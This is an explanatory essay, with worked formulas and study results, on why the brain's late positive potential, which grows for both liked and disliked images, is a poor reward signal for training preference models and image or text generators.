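# The late positive potential as a training signal for preference models

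## What the late positive potential is and what a reward model needs

The late positive potential (LPP) is a slow electrical response of the brain that can be measured with electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). It begins a few tenths of a second after a person sees something emotionally significant and can last for several seconds. Psychologists have long used it to study emotion and attention. More recently, machine learning researchers have begun to use EEG in place of ratings that people give by hand, or alongside them. The LPP looks like a candidate for this use because it grows when something matters to the viewer, but it grows both for things people like and for things they strongly dislike.

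The LPP rises for both delightful and disgusting pictures, so a system that treats a larger LPP as a higher reward would learn to produce more of each. In *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components*, Schupp, Flösch and Flaisch (2024) showed sixteen students an erotic picture, a picture of a mutilated body and a neutral picture of a person, each 800 times. The students found the erotic pictures pleasant (an average rating of 6.9), the mutilations very unpleasant (2.2) and the neutral ones in between (4.7). The LPP was 0.61 microvolts (millionths of a volt) larger for the erotic picture than for the neutral one, and 0.57 microvolts larger for the mutilation. These two figures come from different groups of electrodes, so they can't be used to compare the erotic picture with the mutilation.

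Whether a signal like that can become a reward that distinguishes the two pictures depends on what the LPP measures and what information goes into a reward model.

### From scalp voltage to a number

The EEG records the activity of many brain processes together with blinks, muscle tension and electrical interference. The response to a single picture is a small part of this signal. To isolate it, researchers compute an event-related potential (ERP), the part of the EEG that follows an event at a fixed delay.

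Revers, Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating Affective Salience and Valence in (Very) Long‐Latency ERPs*, followed a fairly standard procedure. Their 224 participants each viewed 50 pleasant, 50 neutral and 50 unpleasant photographs, for two seconds per photograph. A cap of 32 electrodes recorded the voltage 512 times a second. Voltage is always a difference between two points, so the researchers measured it relative to the average of two electrodes on the bones behind the ears. They filtered out slow drift and fast noise. They then time-locked the recording by cutting it into segments, each running from one second before a picture appeared to 2.5 seconds after, and aligning the segments at the moment the picture appeared. They corrected for eye movements and threw out segments with implausible jumps in voltage.

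Next, they subtracted the average voltage in the 200 milliseconds (ms) before the picture appeared from each segment. This baseline correction means that amplitudes measure the change from the voltage just before the picture. They then averaged the segments in each category, about 43 per person after the rejections, to get one waveform per category. To get a single LPP amplitude from each waveform, they took the mean voltage from 500 to 1300 ms after picture onset over four electrodes at the top and centre-back of the head.

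Averaging does most of the work here. Write the voltage in trial k, at time t after onset, as a response that is the same every time plus noise that is not:

x(k, t) = s(t) + n(k, t)

Averaging over N trials leaves s(t) unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √N, if the noise is independent from trial to trial. Suppose the noise in a single trial's amplitude has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Averaging 43 trials would reduce it to about 1.5 microvolts, still more than twice a difference of 0.6. Averaging the 660 or so usable trials per picture that Schupp and colleagues kept would reduce it to 0.4. When they reran the analysis on only the first 100 showings of each picture, the share of students with a statistically reliable LPP effect fell to 38 per cent for the erotic picture and 31 per cent for the mutilation picture.

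Laboratory studies can get around this by using more trials or more people. But in reward training, a user normally looks at a generated image or a chatbot's answer only once, so if every output needs a label, each label has to come from one noisy trial.

### Where and when the LPP appears

According to Revers and colleagues, the LPP starts at around 400 ms, peaks between 600 and 1000 ms, and can last as long as six seconds. It is usually largest over the centre and back of the scalp. Hajcak and Foti (2020), in their review *Significance?... Significance!*, put the start earlier, within 300 ms.

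Some of this spread comes from labelling. Hajcak, MacNamara and Olvet (2010), in *Event-Related Potentials, Emotion, and Emotion Regulation*, collected the windows that different laboratories had used to score the LPP: 300 to 600 ms in one study, 400 to 1000 ms in others, and 416 to 456 ms in one case. An LPP amplitude therefore means little without its window and electrodes. Amplitudes also vary between studies. *The time course of emotional picture processing*, which showed pictures in rapid succession, reports average LPPs of 7.69 microvolts for negative pictures, 6.34 for positive and 4.37 for neutral. These differences are several times larger than the ones Schupp and colleagues found with single pictures repeated hundreds of times.

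The LPP also overlaps with the P3 (or P300), an older and better-known positive ERP at roughly 300 to 500 ms. The classic way to produce a P3 is the oddball task, in which a participant hears a beep on 80 per cent of trials and a boop on the other 20 per cent, and has to count the boops. The rare boops produce a larger P3. Even when two sounds are equally common, the one the participant has to count produces a larger P3 than the one to ignore, so rarity is not essential. Emotional pictures raise the LPP even when they are not rare and nobody has to count them.

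Hajcak and Foti lean towards treating the P3 and the LPP as one response. They suggest that both reflect the significance of a stimulus, meaning how far it activates the brain's systems for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones. On this view, the instructions make an oddball target significant, while a picture of a wound is significant without them. The P3 is brief and the LPP long, but they point to an experiment in which participants judged how long a target lasted instead of counting targets. The P3 then lasted longer and resembled an LPP. Other evidence, some of it from Hajcak's own group, points against this view. Hajcak and colleagues describe a statistical decomposition of the responses to emotional pictures that separated an effect at about 350 ms towards the back of the head from later ones at about 850 and 1600 ms that reached further forward.

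The overlap complicates using the LPP as a reward, whichever side is right. Surprise and task relevance can raise the voltage early in the LPP's window, and neither has much to do with liking.

### Valence, arousal, salience and preference

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is to a person. Arousal is how activated or calm it makes the person feel. The two can vary independently. Revers and colleagues chose pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs whose published valence ratings were far apart (averages of 7.49, 4.96 and 2.49 out of 9) but whose arousal ratings were similar (5.37, 4.99 and 5.48).

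Affective salience is the distance of valence from neutral in either direction, or valence with its sign taken off. On a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), with neutral at 5, Revers and colleagues calculated it as

salience = |rating − 5|

| Rating | Direction | Salience (distance from 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | liked | 4 |
| 8 | liked | 3 |
| 5 | neither | 0 |
| 2 | disliked | 3 |
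| 1 | disliked | 4 |

A picture rated 8 and a picture rated 2 both have a salience of 3, so the rating can't be recovered from the salience alone. The researchers calculated each person's distance from the midpoint for each picture before averaging. This means that one viewer's 3 and another's 7 cancel out in the average valence, but each adds a salience of 2 to the average salience. The neutral set had a mean valence of 4.51, only half a point from the midpoint, but a mean salience of 1.48.

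Salience and arousal can differ: a photograph of a sleeping puppy may be salient because it is very pleasant, but also calming. Specialists disagree about which the LPP follows more closely. Bradley, Keil and Lang (2012), in *Orienting and Emotional Perception*, describe it as largest for the pictures that people rate as most arousing, whether erotic or violent, while Revers and colleagues found that salience predicted it better. Settling this would not make the LPP much more useful as a reward, because neither salience nor arousal indicates whether the viewer was pleased.

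Preference has a direction and a strength. For a single thing, direction is whether the person likes or dislikes it, and strength is how much, which is the same as salience on the scale above. For a pair of things, direction is which one the person prefers, and strength is the size of the gap between them, which can differ from the salience of either. Pictures rated 8 and 2 are equally salient but six points apart. If the ratings are 8 and 7, both pictures are well away from neutral, but the preference between them is slight.

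### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is trained to score outputs to predict human preference. Developers then use the scores to train another system, the policy, such as a chatbot or an image generator. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) divides the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into collecting the feedback, training the reward model on it, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

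The feedback usually consists of choices between pairs. A person sees two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the probability that the person prefers A is the logistic function σ of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points for A gives 0.88. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

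Loss = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 2. If the person chose A, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss. If the person chose B, it adds 2.13, and the next training step raises B's score and lowers A's. This adjustment is larger when the model scored A further above B.

Only differences between scores count in this formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. To compute the loss, one output in each pair must be labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. Nobody has to report how much better the chosen output was, because the size of the gap emerges from how consistently people choose one kind of output over another across many pairs. The LPP gives a rough measure of how strongly a person responds to each item, but it doesn't provide the chosen and rejected labels that the loss requires.

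Once the reward model exists, the policy generates an output y for a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x))

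where π is the policy's probability for the output, πref is the starting model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit mistakes in the scores. It does not correct them, and a policy trained on scores that favour disgusting pictures will drift towards making disgusting pictures.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected outputs. Its loss has the same logistic form, but replaces each output's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that output to the starting model's.

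### Why anyone wants brain signals here

Collecting explicit choices takes money, time and attention. Harada and Oseki mention the work of selecting and training annotators, building trust with them and coordinating them at scale, and they propose to infer preferences from EEG while people simply read. Another language model can already make the choices more cheaply, but they reply that people often disagree with such a model's judgements, citing three earlier studies that found disagreement of up to 10, 22 and 46 per cent.

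Giving feedback can also interfere with the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) gives this as a reason to use error-related potentials (ErrPs), which are ERPs that appear when a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. ErrPs are involuntary, so someone watching a robot could give feedback without stopping to press a button.

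Some people cannot give explicit feedback at all. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers users with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which takes away control of the muscles, including those for speech, but often leaves thought and preference intact. Its system estimates from EEG whether a viewer is satisfied with a generated image and, if not, rewrites the prompt and tries again.

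The argument from cost is the weaker one for now. Revers and colleagues needed about half an hour to prepare each participant for a session of about twenty minutes and 150 pictures, and an annotator with a mouse could label many pairs in that time. The cheaper mobile headsets that Harada and Oseki point to may change this. The argument from access does not depend on the price of a label, but it has not yet been tested on the people it concerns; the ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were all healthy.

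### Where the direction could come from

If the LPP really has no direction, it cannot by itself rank a liked thing above a disliked one. The main proposals each bring the missing direction in from somewhere else, or do without the LPP:

- The situation may supply it, since among things already known to be pleasant a larger LPP could mean greater liking. Carlton, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Examination of Modulation of the LPP by Personal Preference Rankings*, did find a somewhat larger LPP for the kinds of pleasant thing that students ranked highest than for those they ranked lowest (3.49 against 2.73 microvolts).
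- Other parts of the brain response may supply it, such as the stretch from 1500 ms onwards in which Revers and colleagues found amplitudes ordered by valence.
- A decoder, meaning a model trained to predict a label such as "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" from EEG, may learn the direction from examples that people have labelled.
- Designers may turn to signals that are tied to good or bad outcomes, either ErrPs or the reward positivity, an ERP at about 200 to 350 ms after feedback that grows when the outcome is better than expected.
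- The person may give the direction with an ordinary choice, leaving the LPP to indicate only how much that choice should count.

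## What makes the late positive potential larger

How well these proposals could work depends on what makes the LPP larger. The usual explanation is motivated attention, which the psychologists Peter Lang, Margaret Bradley, Bruce Cuthbert and Harald Schupp developed with colleagues. It is based on two systems in the brain. The appetitive system responds to things that sustain life, such as food, sex and offspring, and the defensive system responds to things that threaten it. Both evolved to make an animal notice what matters and get ready to act, so both draw attention. On this account, the LPP reflects how strongly either system responds and looks much the same for both.

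### Motivated attention and the classic picture studies

According to Bradley and colleagues, the process starts when something in view, such as a snake, matches a memory with motivational significance. The match activates one of the two systems. Attention then turns to the thing in view. The eyes fixate on it more often, the pupils widen, the palms sweat and the heart briefly slows. These changes are part of the orienting response, which Ivan Pavlov first described in animals turning their eyes and ears towards anything new. Emotional pictures strengthen the response even when nobody has told the viewer to look for them.

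Experiments with distracting sounds give one reason to link the LPP to attention. While someone looks at a picture, the experimenter plays an unrelated noise. The noise produces a smaller P3 if the picture is emotional, and the larger the LPP to the picture, the smaller the P3 to the noise. Bradley and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off within a limited supply of attention. But after a picture has appeared many times in a row, the P3 to the noise no longer depends on whether the picture is emotional, while the LPP to the picture still does. The researchers suggest that the LPP tracks the activation of the motivational systems, which repetition leaves intact, while the P3 to the noise tracks how much attention is left over. That would fit the students in the previous section whose LPPs still separated emotional from neutral pictures over 800 showings of each.

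*Brain potentials in affective picture processing* (Cuthbert, Schupp and colleagues, 2000) did the most to set the pattern for later work. The researchers showed each picture for six seconds, far longer than usual in ERP research, so that they could also record sweating and heart rate, which change slowly. A positive shift began 200 to 300 ms after the picture appeared, peaked at about one second and lasted for most of the six seconds. Emotional pictures produced a larger shift than neutral ones. The shift was larger still for pictures that people found more arousing and that set off stronger bodily responses, such as erotic and violent scenes. It did not depend on how often each type of picture had appeared recently, which is evidence against it being an ordinary response to rare events.

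Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues (2004), in *Brain processes in emotional perception*, sorted pictures by content and found the largest LPPs for erotic scenes and for scenes of threat and mutilation. These contents should activate the appetitive and defensive systems most. However, the researchers assumed which contents were motivationally strong and did not measure this separately, which weakens the argument. The bodily responses in the six-second experiment help a little, since they are a second sign of activation. But people sweat at both erotic and violent pictures, so sweating, like the LPP, does not show which of the two systems is active.

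### A test with 224 people

Revers and colleagues had a much larger sample than most EEG studies, and their three categories of photograph differed widely in pleasantness but had similar average arousal. After each photograph, participants rated how pleasant and how arousing it was, from 1 to 9. The researchers compared brain responses to two categories at every electrode and every moment, so they didn't have to guess in advance when the responses would differ. They grouped neighbouring differences into clusters, then shuffled the category labels many times to see how often chance would produce a cluster as large.

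Pleasant pictures produced larger amplitudes than neutral ones from 186 to 1332 ms. Unpleasant pictures produced larger amplitudes than neutral ones from 268 ms until the recording ended at 2500 ms. Between roughly 500 and 1300 ms, both kinds of emotional picture stood above the neutral ones in the way that the classic studies would predict. (From 1500 ms the three categories fell into order of valence instead.)

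The researchers then asked which rating best predicted the LPP. For each person they took the average amplitude from 500 to 1300 ms in each of the three categories, along with that person's average rating for the category, and fitted a straight line:

amplitude = a + b × rating

The slope b is the change in microvolts associated with each additional point on the rating scale. Both a and b could vary from person to person. Revers and colleagues fitted one such model for each kind of rating. The p value is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed if the rating and the LPP were unrelated.

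| Rating | Slope (microvolts per point) | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Affective salience | 1.02 | below 0.001 |
| Arousal | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| Valence | −0.09 | 0.07 |

The salience slope means that the LPP was about one microvolt larger for a category one point further from neutral, in either direction. Average salience was 1.48 for the neutral pictures, 2.28 for the pleasant ones and 2.72 for the unpleasant ones. The line therefore predicts that the LPP is about 0.8 microvolts larger for pleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and about 1.3 microvolts larger for unpleasant pictures.

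People rated the unpleasant pictures 0.78 points more arousing than the neutral ones, so the arousal slope predicts a much smaller difference, about 0.2 microvolts.

As valence rises from 2.60 (the average unpleasant picture) to 6.87 (the average pleasant one), the predicted LPP falls by about 0.4 microvolts, and the slope isn't statistically significant. The LPP can still depend on how pleasant a picture is, because a straight line fitted to a response that is high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle is nearly flat, however strong the response is at the ends.

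The first two slopes, 1.02 for salience and 0.30 for arousal, can't be compared directly because salience was rated from 0 to 4 and arousal from 1 to 9. Putting both ratings into one model gives a better comparison. In this experiment, Revers and colleagues found that adding arousal to a model that already had salience did not improve its prediction of the LPP (p = 0.64), but adding salience to a model that already had arousal did (p < 0.001).

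This finding has two limitations. Revers and colleagues deliberately kept arousal similar across the categories, and they warn that a more ordinary set of pictures might give a different result. The models also use only three averages per person, so they describe how the LPP differs between categories of picture, but not whether it follows the ratings from one picture to the next, as a reward model would need it to.

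### Does the LPP favour the negative?

Revers and colleagues also found larger amplitudes for unpleasant than for pleasant pictures from 656 ms onwards. Other laboratories have found the same, and many psychologists attribute it to a negativity bias, meaning that people process bad things more than equally good ones. This may be because missing a predator was worse for our ancestors than missing a meal. If the bias were dependable, a very large LPP would be weak evidence of dislike.

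*The time course of emotional picture processing* found that the LPP was largest for negative pictures and smallest for neutral ones, but the experiment was unusual. Eighteen students watched streams of 14 images, each on screen for 116 ms, and had to report the sex of a face and then whether a later picture was positive, neutral or negative. The emotional pictures were therefore targets, and the researchers measured the LPP from 400 to 500 ms, where it overlaps with the P3. The neutral pictures were also less arousing (3.76, against 5.61 for the positive and 5.97 for the negative). The gap between negative and positive pictures is harder to attribute to arousal, because their arousal ratings did not differ reliably. But that gap rests on six pictures of each kind, and the choice of pictures matters a great deal.

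Weinberg and Hajcak (2010), in *Beyond Good and Evil*, divided pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures into three types each, with 15 pictures per type. Sixty-four students viewed the pictures passively and rated them afterwards. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 and the LPP amplitude from 400 to 1000 ms. A negative amplitude means the voltage was lower than just before the picture appeared.

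| Content | Pleasantness | Arousal | LPP (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic couples | 6.80 | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Babies, families, cuddly animals | 7.63 | 4.48 | 4.37 |
| Exciting sports | 6.78 | 4.22 | −0.62 |
| Neutral scenes with people | 5.06 | 1.96 | 1.54 |
| Neutral scenes without people | 5.21 | 1.85 | −1.47 |
| Household objects | 4.94 | 1.43 | −1.51 |
| Mutilation | 1.70 | 6.78 | 7.02 |
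| Threat | 2.80 | 5.35 | 5.53 |
| Disgust | 2.14 | 5.44 | 2.79 |

The LPP's apparent negativity bias depended on which pictures were included. Across whole categories, unpleasant pictures produced a larger LPP than pleasant ones (5.10 against 3.73 microvolts), but sports pictures lowered the pleasant average. Erotic and mutilation pictures did not differ reliably, and neither did threat pictures and pictures of babies and families. When Weinberg and Hajcak left out the atypical type in each category (sports, disgust and neutral scenes with people), the averages were 6.28 for unpleasant and 5.89 for pleasant, a difference well within chance. A Bayesian test, which can weigh evidence for no difference, favoured no difference by more than six to one.

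They also reexamined the experiments that had suggested a negativity bias. In an influential 1998 experiment, the pleasant pictures were either a rollercoaster and a race car or a pizza and ice cream, while the unpleasant ones included mutilation and threat. In another set of studies, 27 of the 40 pleasant pictures were of the exciting kind.

The bias reverses when the positive pictures include enough erotica. In *Neural Correlates of Processing Negative and Sexually Arousing Pictures*, Bailey, West and Mullaney (2012) chose erotic and violent pictures with nearly identical published arousal ratings (6.33 and 6.30). Among pictures of people, the 40 students' LPPs averaged 7.88 microvolts for erotic pictures, 4.48 for violent ones, 3.99 for other negative ones, 3.32 for other positive ones and 1.52 for neutral ones. When the researchers pooled the erotic pictures with the other positive ones,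 positive pictures had a larger LPP than negative ones (5.60 against 4.32). For pictures of animals, the LPP did not differ between positive, neutral and negative ones.

Whether the LPP seems larger for pleasant or unpleasant pictures depends largely on which pictures the experimenter chose. Someone labelling generated images therefore could not assume that an unusually large response was more likely to mean dislike than liking.

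On a scale from 1 to 4, the students in Bailey and colleagues' study gave the erotic pictures an average of 2.86 for pleasantness and the neutral pictures of people 2.81. This difference was not significant, yet the LPP was about five times as large for the erotic pictures. Some of this may come from averaging over people who liked the erotic pictures and people who didn't, since those ratings varied more than the neutral ones. Even so, a system that rewarded large LPPs would strongly favour erotica for this group, despite their similar average ratings for the two kinds of picture.

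### Significance, attention and the task

Arousal alone doesn't easily explain the results for the sports pictures, because people rate them as exciting. Hajcak and Foti think significance explains the results better. Skydiving may be thrilling, but a photograph of someone else doing it doesn't show the viewer a potential mate or a threat. They also note that the LPP is larger for some things that are significant without being especially emotional, such as the faces of relatives and romantic partners, and a person's own name and face.

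Hajcak and Foti's account extends motivated attention more than it competes with it. Bradley had already proposed that the LPP signals significance. Hajcak and Foti keep that definition but add that a person's circumstances and goals can raise or lower a picture's significance. If they are right, changing what a viewer is doing should change the LPP even when the picture stays the same.

Bradley and colleagues report that making a picture relevant to the task enlarges the late positive potential (LPP), whether the picture is emotional or neutral. Hajcak and Foti describe an experiment in which participants decided either whether a picture was emotional or how many people were in it. The LPP was smaller when they counted people. In another experiment, participants looked freely at an unpleasant picture for three seconds and were then told to concentrate on either an arousing part of it or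 a neutral one. The LPP fell when they turned to the neutral part.

Reinterpreting a picture also reduces the LPP. Participants who told themselves that nobody had been badly hurt in a photograph of a car crash had smaller LPPs when they saw it again. In one study the reduction was still present half an hour later. This reduction could mean that the picture had become less upsetting, in which case a measure of emotion should fall. But counting the people in a picture also reduces the LPP, even though the task gives viewers no reason to like or dislike the picture any less.

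Nordström and Wiens (2012), in *Emotional event-related potentials are larger to figures than scenes*, tested the effect of inattention more strictly than earlier studies. Those studies had often given people different tasks when they attended to the pictures and when they ignored them, so the tasks might have changed the brain response. Nordström and Wiens had people press a button whenever they saw the letter N, and changed only whether they looked for it among letters on top of the picture or around it. They analysed only the trials without an N, in which the display was identical in both conditions. The LPP difference between negative and neutral pictures was smaller when people attended to the surrounding letters, but it did not disappear, whereas several of the earlier studies had found no difference, particularly when the pictures were off to one side.

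They also mention an experiment in which unattended pictures of mutilated bodies enlarged the LPP if the viewers thought the pictures showed real scenes. When LPPs are used to train image generators, viewers usually know that the images are artificial, so their LPPs might be smaller than they would be for photographs. This experiment alone isn't enough to show that.

The response to text may depend on the task even more. In *The neural dynamics of political socio-pragmatic violations*, participants judged whether they agreed with political statements and how sympathetic and competent the speaker seemed. The researchers expected more pejorative wording to produce a larger P3 and LPP, but it did not. They suggest this was because nobody had asked the participants to evaluate the emotional content while reading. The null result could have other causes, but the participants' task was similar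 to that of an annotator who checks whether a chatbot's answer is correct.

### What came before

A picture's effect also depends on the pictures shown around it. In the 1990s John Cacioppo and his colleagues adapted the oddball task to study how people evaluate things. They showed runs of pictures of one kind, such as pleasant ones, with an occasional picture of another kind, such as an unpleasant one. The late positivity was larger for the occasional picture. Its amplitude in these experiments seemed to reflect evaluative distance, which is how far an item lies from those around it on a scale from good to bad. Hurtado, Haye and colleagues (2009) summarise later work of this kind in *Contextual blending of ingroup/outgroup face stimuli and word valence*. In that work, a negative item among positive ones produced a larger response than a positive item among negative ones, whether or not the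 task asked people to judge good from bad.

*Affective picture processing* (Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues, 2000) notes that earlier experiments had found larger responses to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones, even when the pictures came in random order and no run of one kind set up an expectation. This conflicts with the idea that the LPP depends only on evaluative distance. If it did, a pleasant image would produce a large LPP after a string of unpleasant images and a small one after a string of pleasant images.

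Weinberg and Hajcak showed the pictures in blocks of a single valence, so an erotic picture could hardly stand out for being pleasant. Erotic pictures still produced an LPP eight microvolts larger than the sports pictures in the same block. Hurtado and colleagues also cite an experiment in which pleasant and unpleasant pictures produced the same LPP whether the surrounding pictures had a similar valence or a different one.

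A large LPP therefore doesn't require contrast, but context can still affect the LPP. *In context* reports that angry faces produced a reliably larger LPP than neutral ones when people had first read about a situation that was escalating, but not when they had read about one that was calming down. Anyone collecting LPPs as labels would at least have to randomise the order of the outputs, and each label would still be partly affected by what the person had just seen or read.

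### Arousal, salience or significance

Most researchers agree that strongly emotional pictures, whether pleasant or unpleasant, produce a larger LPP than neutral ones, and that attention to the picture increases the difference. They disagree about which property of the picture the amplitude varies with.

The best evidence for arousal comes from a design that mirrors the one Revers and colleagues used. In *Dissociable Effects of Valence and Arousal on Different Subtypes of Old/New Effect*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had 27 students rate pictures, then sorted the pictures by each student's own ratings. Within the unpleasant set, the less arousing and more arousing halves had nearly the same valence (2.25 and 2.28) but differed in arousal (5.35 and 6.86). The pleasant set split in the same way. Because the halves were nearly equal in valence, they were also nearly equal in distance from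 neutral, so salience could not explain any difference between them. The more arousing pictures still produced a larger positivity over the centre and back of the head from 500 to 800 ms, which is where and when the LPP appears. Valence instead affected a slow wave at the front of the head.

Revers and colleagues compared categories that differed in salience but had similar average arousal, and found that salience affected the size of the late positive potential. Xu and colleagues found an effect of arousal when they varied it and held salience nearly constant. These findings don't really contradict each other, because each design made the other's effect hard to detect. Salience and arousal may both contribute, or both may be proxies for something else.

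Weinberg and Hajcak's table makes the last possibility hard to dismiss. Disgusting and threatening pictures had nearly the same arousal rating (5.44 and 5.35), but the LPP for threatening pictures was twice as large. Salience doesn't explain the size of the LPP any better. Erotic and sports pictures were almost equally far from neutral on average (1.80 and 1.78 points), but their LPPs differed by eight microvolts. At the slope of 1.02 microvolts per point that Revers and colleagues found, that gap would require a difference of about eight points on a scale that stops at four. Average ratings hide disagreement between viewers, and slopes from one laboratory don't transfer exactly to another, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

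Significance fits these cases better, but it may fit them too easily. If researchers decide that sports pictures lack significance because they produce a small LPP, the explanation is circular, so they need a measure of significance that doesn't come from the LPP. *Arousal, subjective significance and the origin of valence aligned words* partly addresses this by comparing words that differed in rated subjective significance. Amplitudes rose from 0.83 microvolts for words of low significance to 1.11 for medium and 1.72 for high. However, these amplitudes are from 270 to 350 ms, in the range of the P3 and before most laboratories start measuring the LPP.

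Whether the LPP follows salience or significance affects how useful a large LPP would be as a label. If it follows salience, it at least measures how far a person's feeling is from neutral. If it follows significance, an image generator could raise it by adding people to the picture, or a face that resembles a relative of the viewer, without making an image the viewer likes more. Hajcak and Foti propose selecting pictures by rated significance instead of valence or arousal and testing whether those ratings predict the LPP better.

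## Why a signal without direction cannot rank liked above disliked

Even if the LPP followed salience perfectly, with no interference from attention, context or the content of the picture, it would still fail as a reward because salience doesn't distinguish liked from disliked. Better electrodes and more data can't remove this problem.

### The argument

Let v be the valence of a picture for one viewer, counted from neutral, so that a rating of 9 becomes +4 and a rating of 1 becomes −4. A simple model of the response is

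amplitude = a + b|v| + noise

A neutral picture produces an average amplitude of a microvolts, and each point of distance from neutral, |v|, adds b microvolts whether the viewer likes or dislikes the picture. The noise has the same distribution in both cases. If a and b are both 1, pictures with valences of +3 and −3 both produce 4 microvolts on average, and a reading of 5.2 microvolts is equally probable for either.

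Someone who sees only the amplitude can work out the probability that the viewer liked the picture with Bayes' rule:

P(liked | amplitude) = P(liked) × P(amplitude | liked) / P(amplitude)

Suppose that the liked and disliked pictures in the set are spread over the same distances from neutral, and leave aside the exactly neutral ones. Every amplitude is then equally probable for liked and disliked pictures, the two amplitude terms cancel, and what remains is

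P(liked | amplitude) = P(liked)

If liking and disliking were equally likely beforehand, they are equally likely afterwards, whatever the amplitude. Any rule for turning amplitudes into guesses will be right half the time. If the viewer likes 70 per cent of the pictures, the best rule is to guess "liked" every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time and makes no use of the EEG. (This is also a reason to be wary of accuracy figures. A decoder tested on images of which people like 90 per cent can score 90 per cent without having learned anything.)

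Amplitude alone also cannot show which of two pictures a viewer prefers. Suppose the amplitudes show that picture A is three points from neutral and picture B is one point from neutral. Whether B is at +1 or −1, the viewer prefers A if they like A and prefers B if they dislike A. The preference depends only on whether the viewer likes or dislikes the picture farther from neutral, which the amplitude does not show.

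### More data, larger networks and other transformations

Averaging the responses to a thousand showings of the same picture would reduce the noise and give a very good estimate of |v|. It would not show whether v is positive or negative, because the signal depends only on |v|.

A larger network doesn't help. Suppose a network is trained to predict which of two pictures a person chose, using the LPP amplitude for each. If liking and disliking are equally likely, it can do no better on new pairs than give each picture a probability of one half, for an average Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A large enough network could get its training loss below 0.69 by memorising the training pairs, but this would not lower its loss on new ones.

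Taking logarithms compresses the large amplitudes but keeps their order, so a picture of a mutilation that ranked above a picture of a puppy still does. Flipping the sign, so that a smaller LPP gives a higher reward, ranks pictures of household objects above both. A reward that peaks at some middle amplitude is highest for pictures that are moderately pleasant or moderately unpleasant.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this kind of problem in general terms, modelling a data source as a function from the true reward to observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of data can distinguish them, and neither can anything computed from that data. The paper also notes that this ambiguity is often harmless. For example, Bradley–Terry scores are determined only up to an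 added constant, which doesn't affect the policy.

The ambiguity in the LPP affects the ranking. Ten pictures with known distances from neutral could be liked or disliked in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different combinations. Each combination has an exact opposite, in which the best picture becomes the worst.

Without further assumptions, choices don't reveal the sign of a preference either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a person who pursues a goal competently behaves just like a person who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. The two explanations are about equally simple, so favouring the simpler one can't decide between them. Inferring preferences from choices therefore requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Ordinary reward models assume that people mostly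 choose what they prefer, which few would dispute. The matching assumption for the LPP would be that people mostly like what they respond to strongly, but the mutilation pictures are a clear counterexample.

### When the pictures constrain each other

The argument so far treats each picture separately. If valence depends on features that pictures share, the distances from neutral can reveal more.

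Suppose a puppy changes a picture's valence by a fixed amount, and blood changes it by another. A picture of a puppy is 2 points from neutral, a picture of blood is 1 point away, and a picture with both is 1 point away. If puppies and blood pushed valence in the same direction, the last picture would be 3 points away, so they must push in opposite directions. Either puppies are pleasant and blood is unpleasant, or the reverse.

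Mathematicians call this problem phase retrieval, and it first arose in X-ray crystallography. *Algebraic theory of phase retrieval* (Bendory and Edidin, 2022) gives the conditions for solving it. With N unknown weights, it takes at least 2N − 1 measurements without signs to recover every possible set of weights, and even then the recovered weights may all have the wrong sign. The measurements must also be varied enough that, however they are split into two groups, at least one group would determine the weights if its signs were known. A model with 500 features would therefore need at least 999 pictures. If the viewer then labelled a single picture as liked or disliked, that would settle the direction of all the others.

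This is an exception to the claim that a larger model can't help, since a network given both the pictures and the amplitudes could in principle exploit it. I doubt it would get far in practice. The result assumes exact distances, and a single trial gives a very noisy estimate. It also assumes that the effects of features add up, which they often won't. By the sums above, a bleeding puppy should be more pleasant than blood alone, but it probably isn't. The last sign also still has to come from a source other than the LPP.

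### A worked ranking

In the salience line that Revers and colleagues fitted, the LPP is about 1.26 microvolts higher for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and 0.82 higher for pleasant pictures. Using the amplitude as a score would therefore rank the unpleasant pictures above the pleasant ones.

If each microvolt counts as one point of Bradley–Terry score, the unpleasant pictures score about 0.45 higher than the pleasant ones. The logistic function turns this difference into a probability of 0.61 that a person prefers the unpleasant picture. The table compares predictions made this way with predictions that use the participants' average valence ratings (6.87, 4.51 and 2.60) as scores.

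| Preference | Probability from LPP | Probability from valence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant over neutral | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pleasant over unpleasant | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Neutral over unpleasant | 0.22 | 0.87 |

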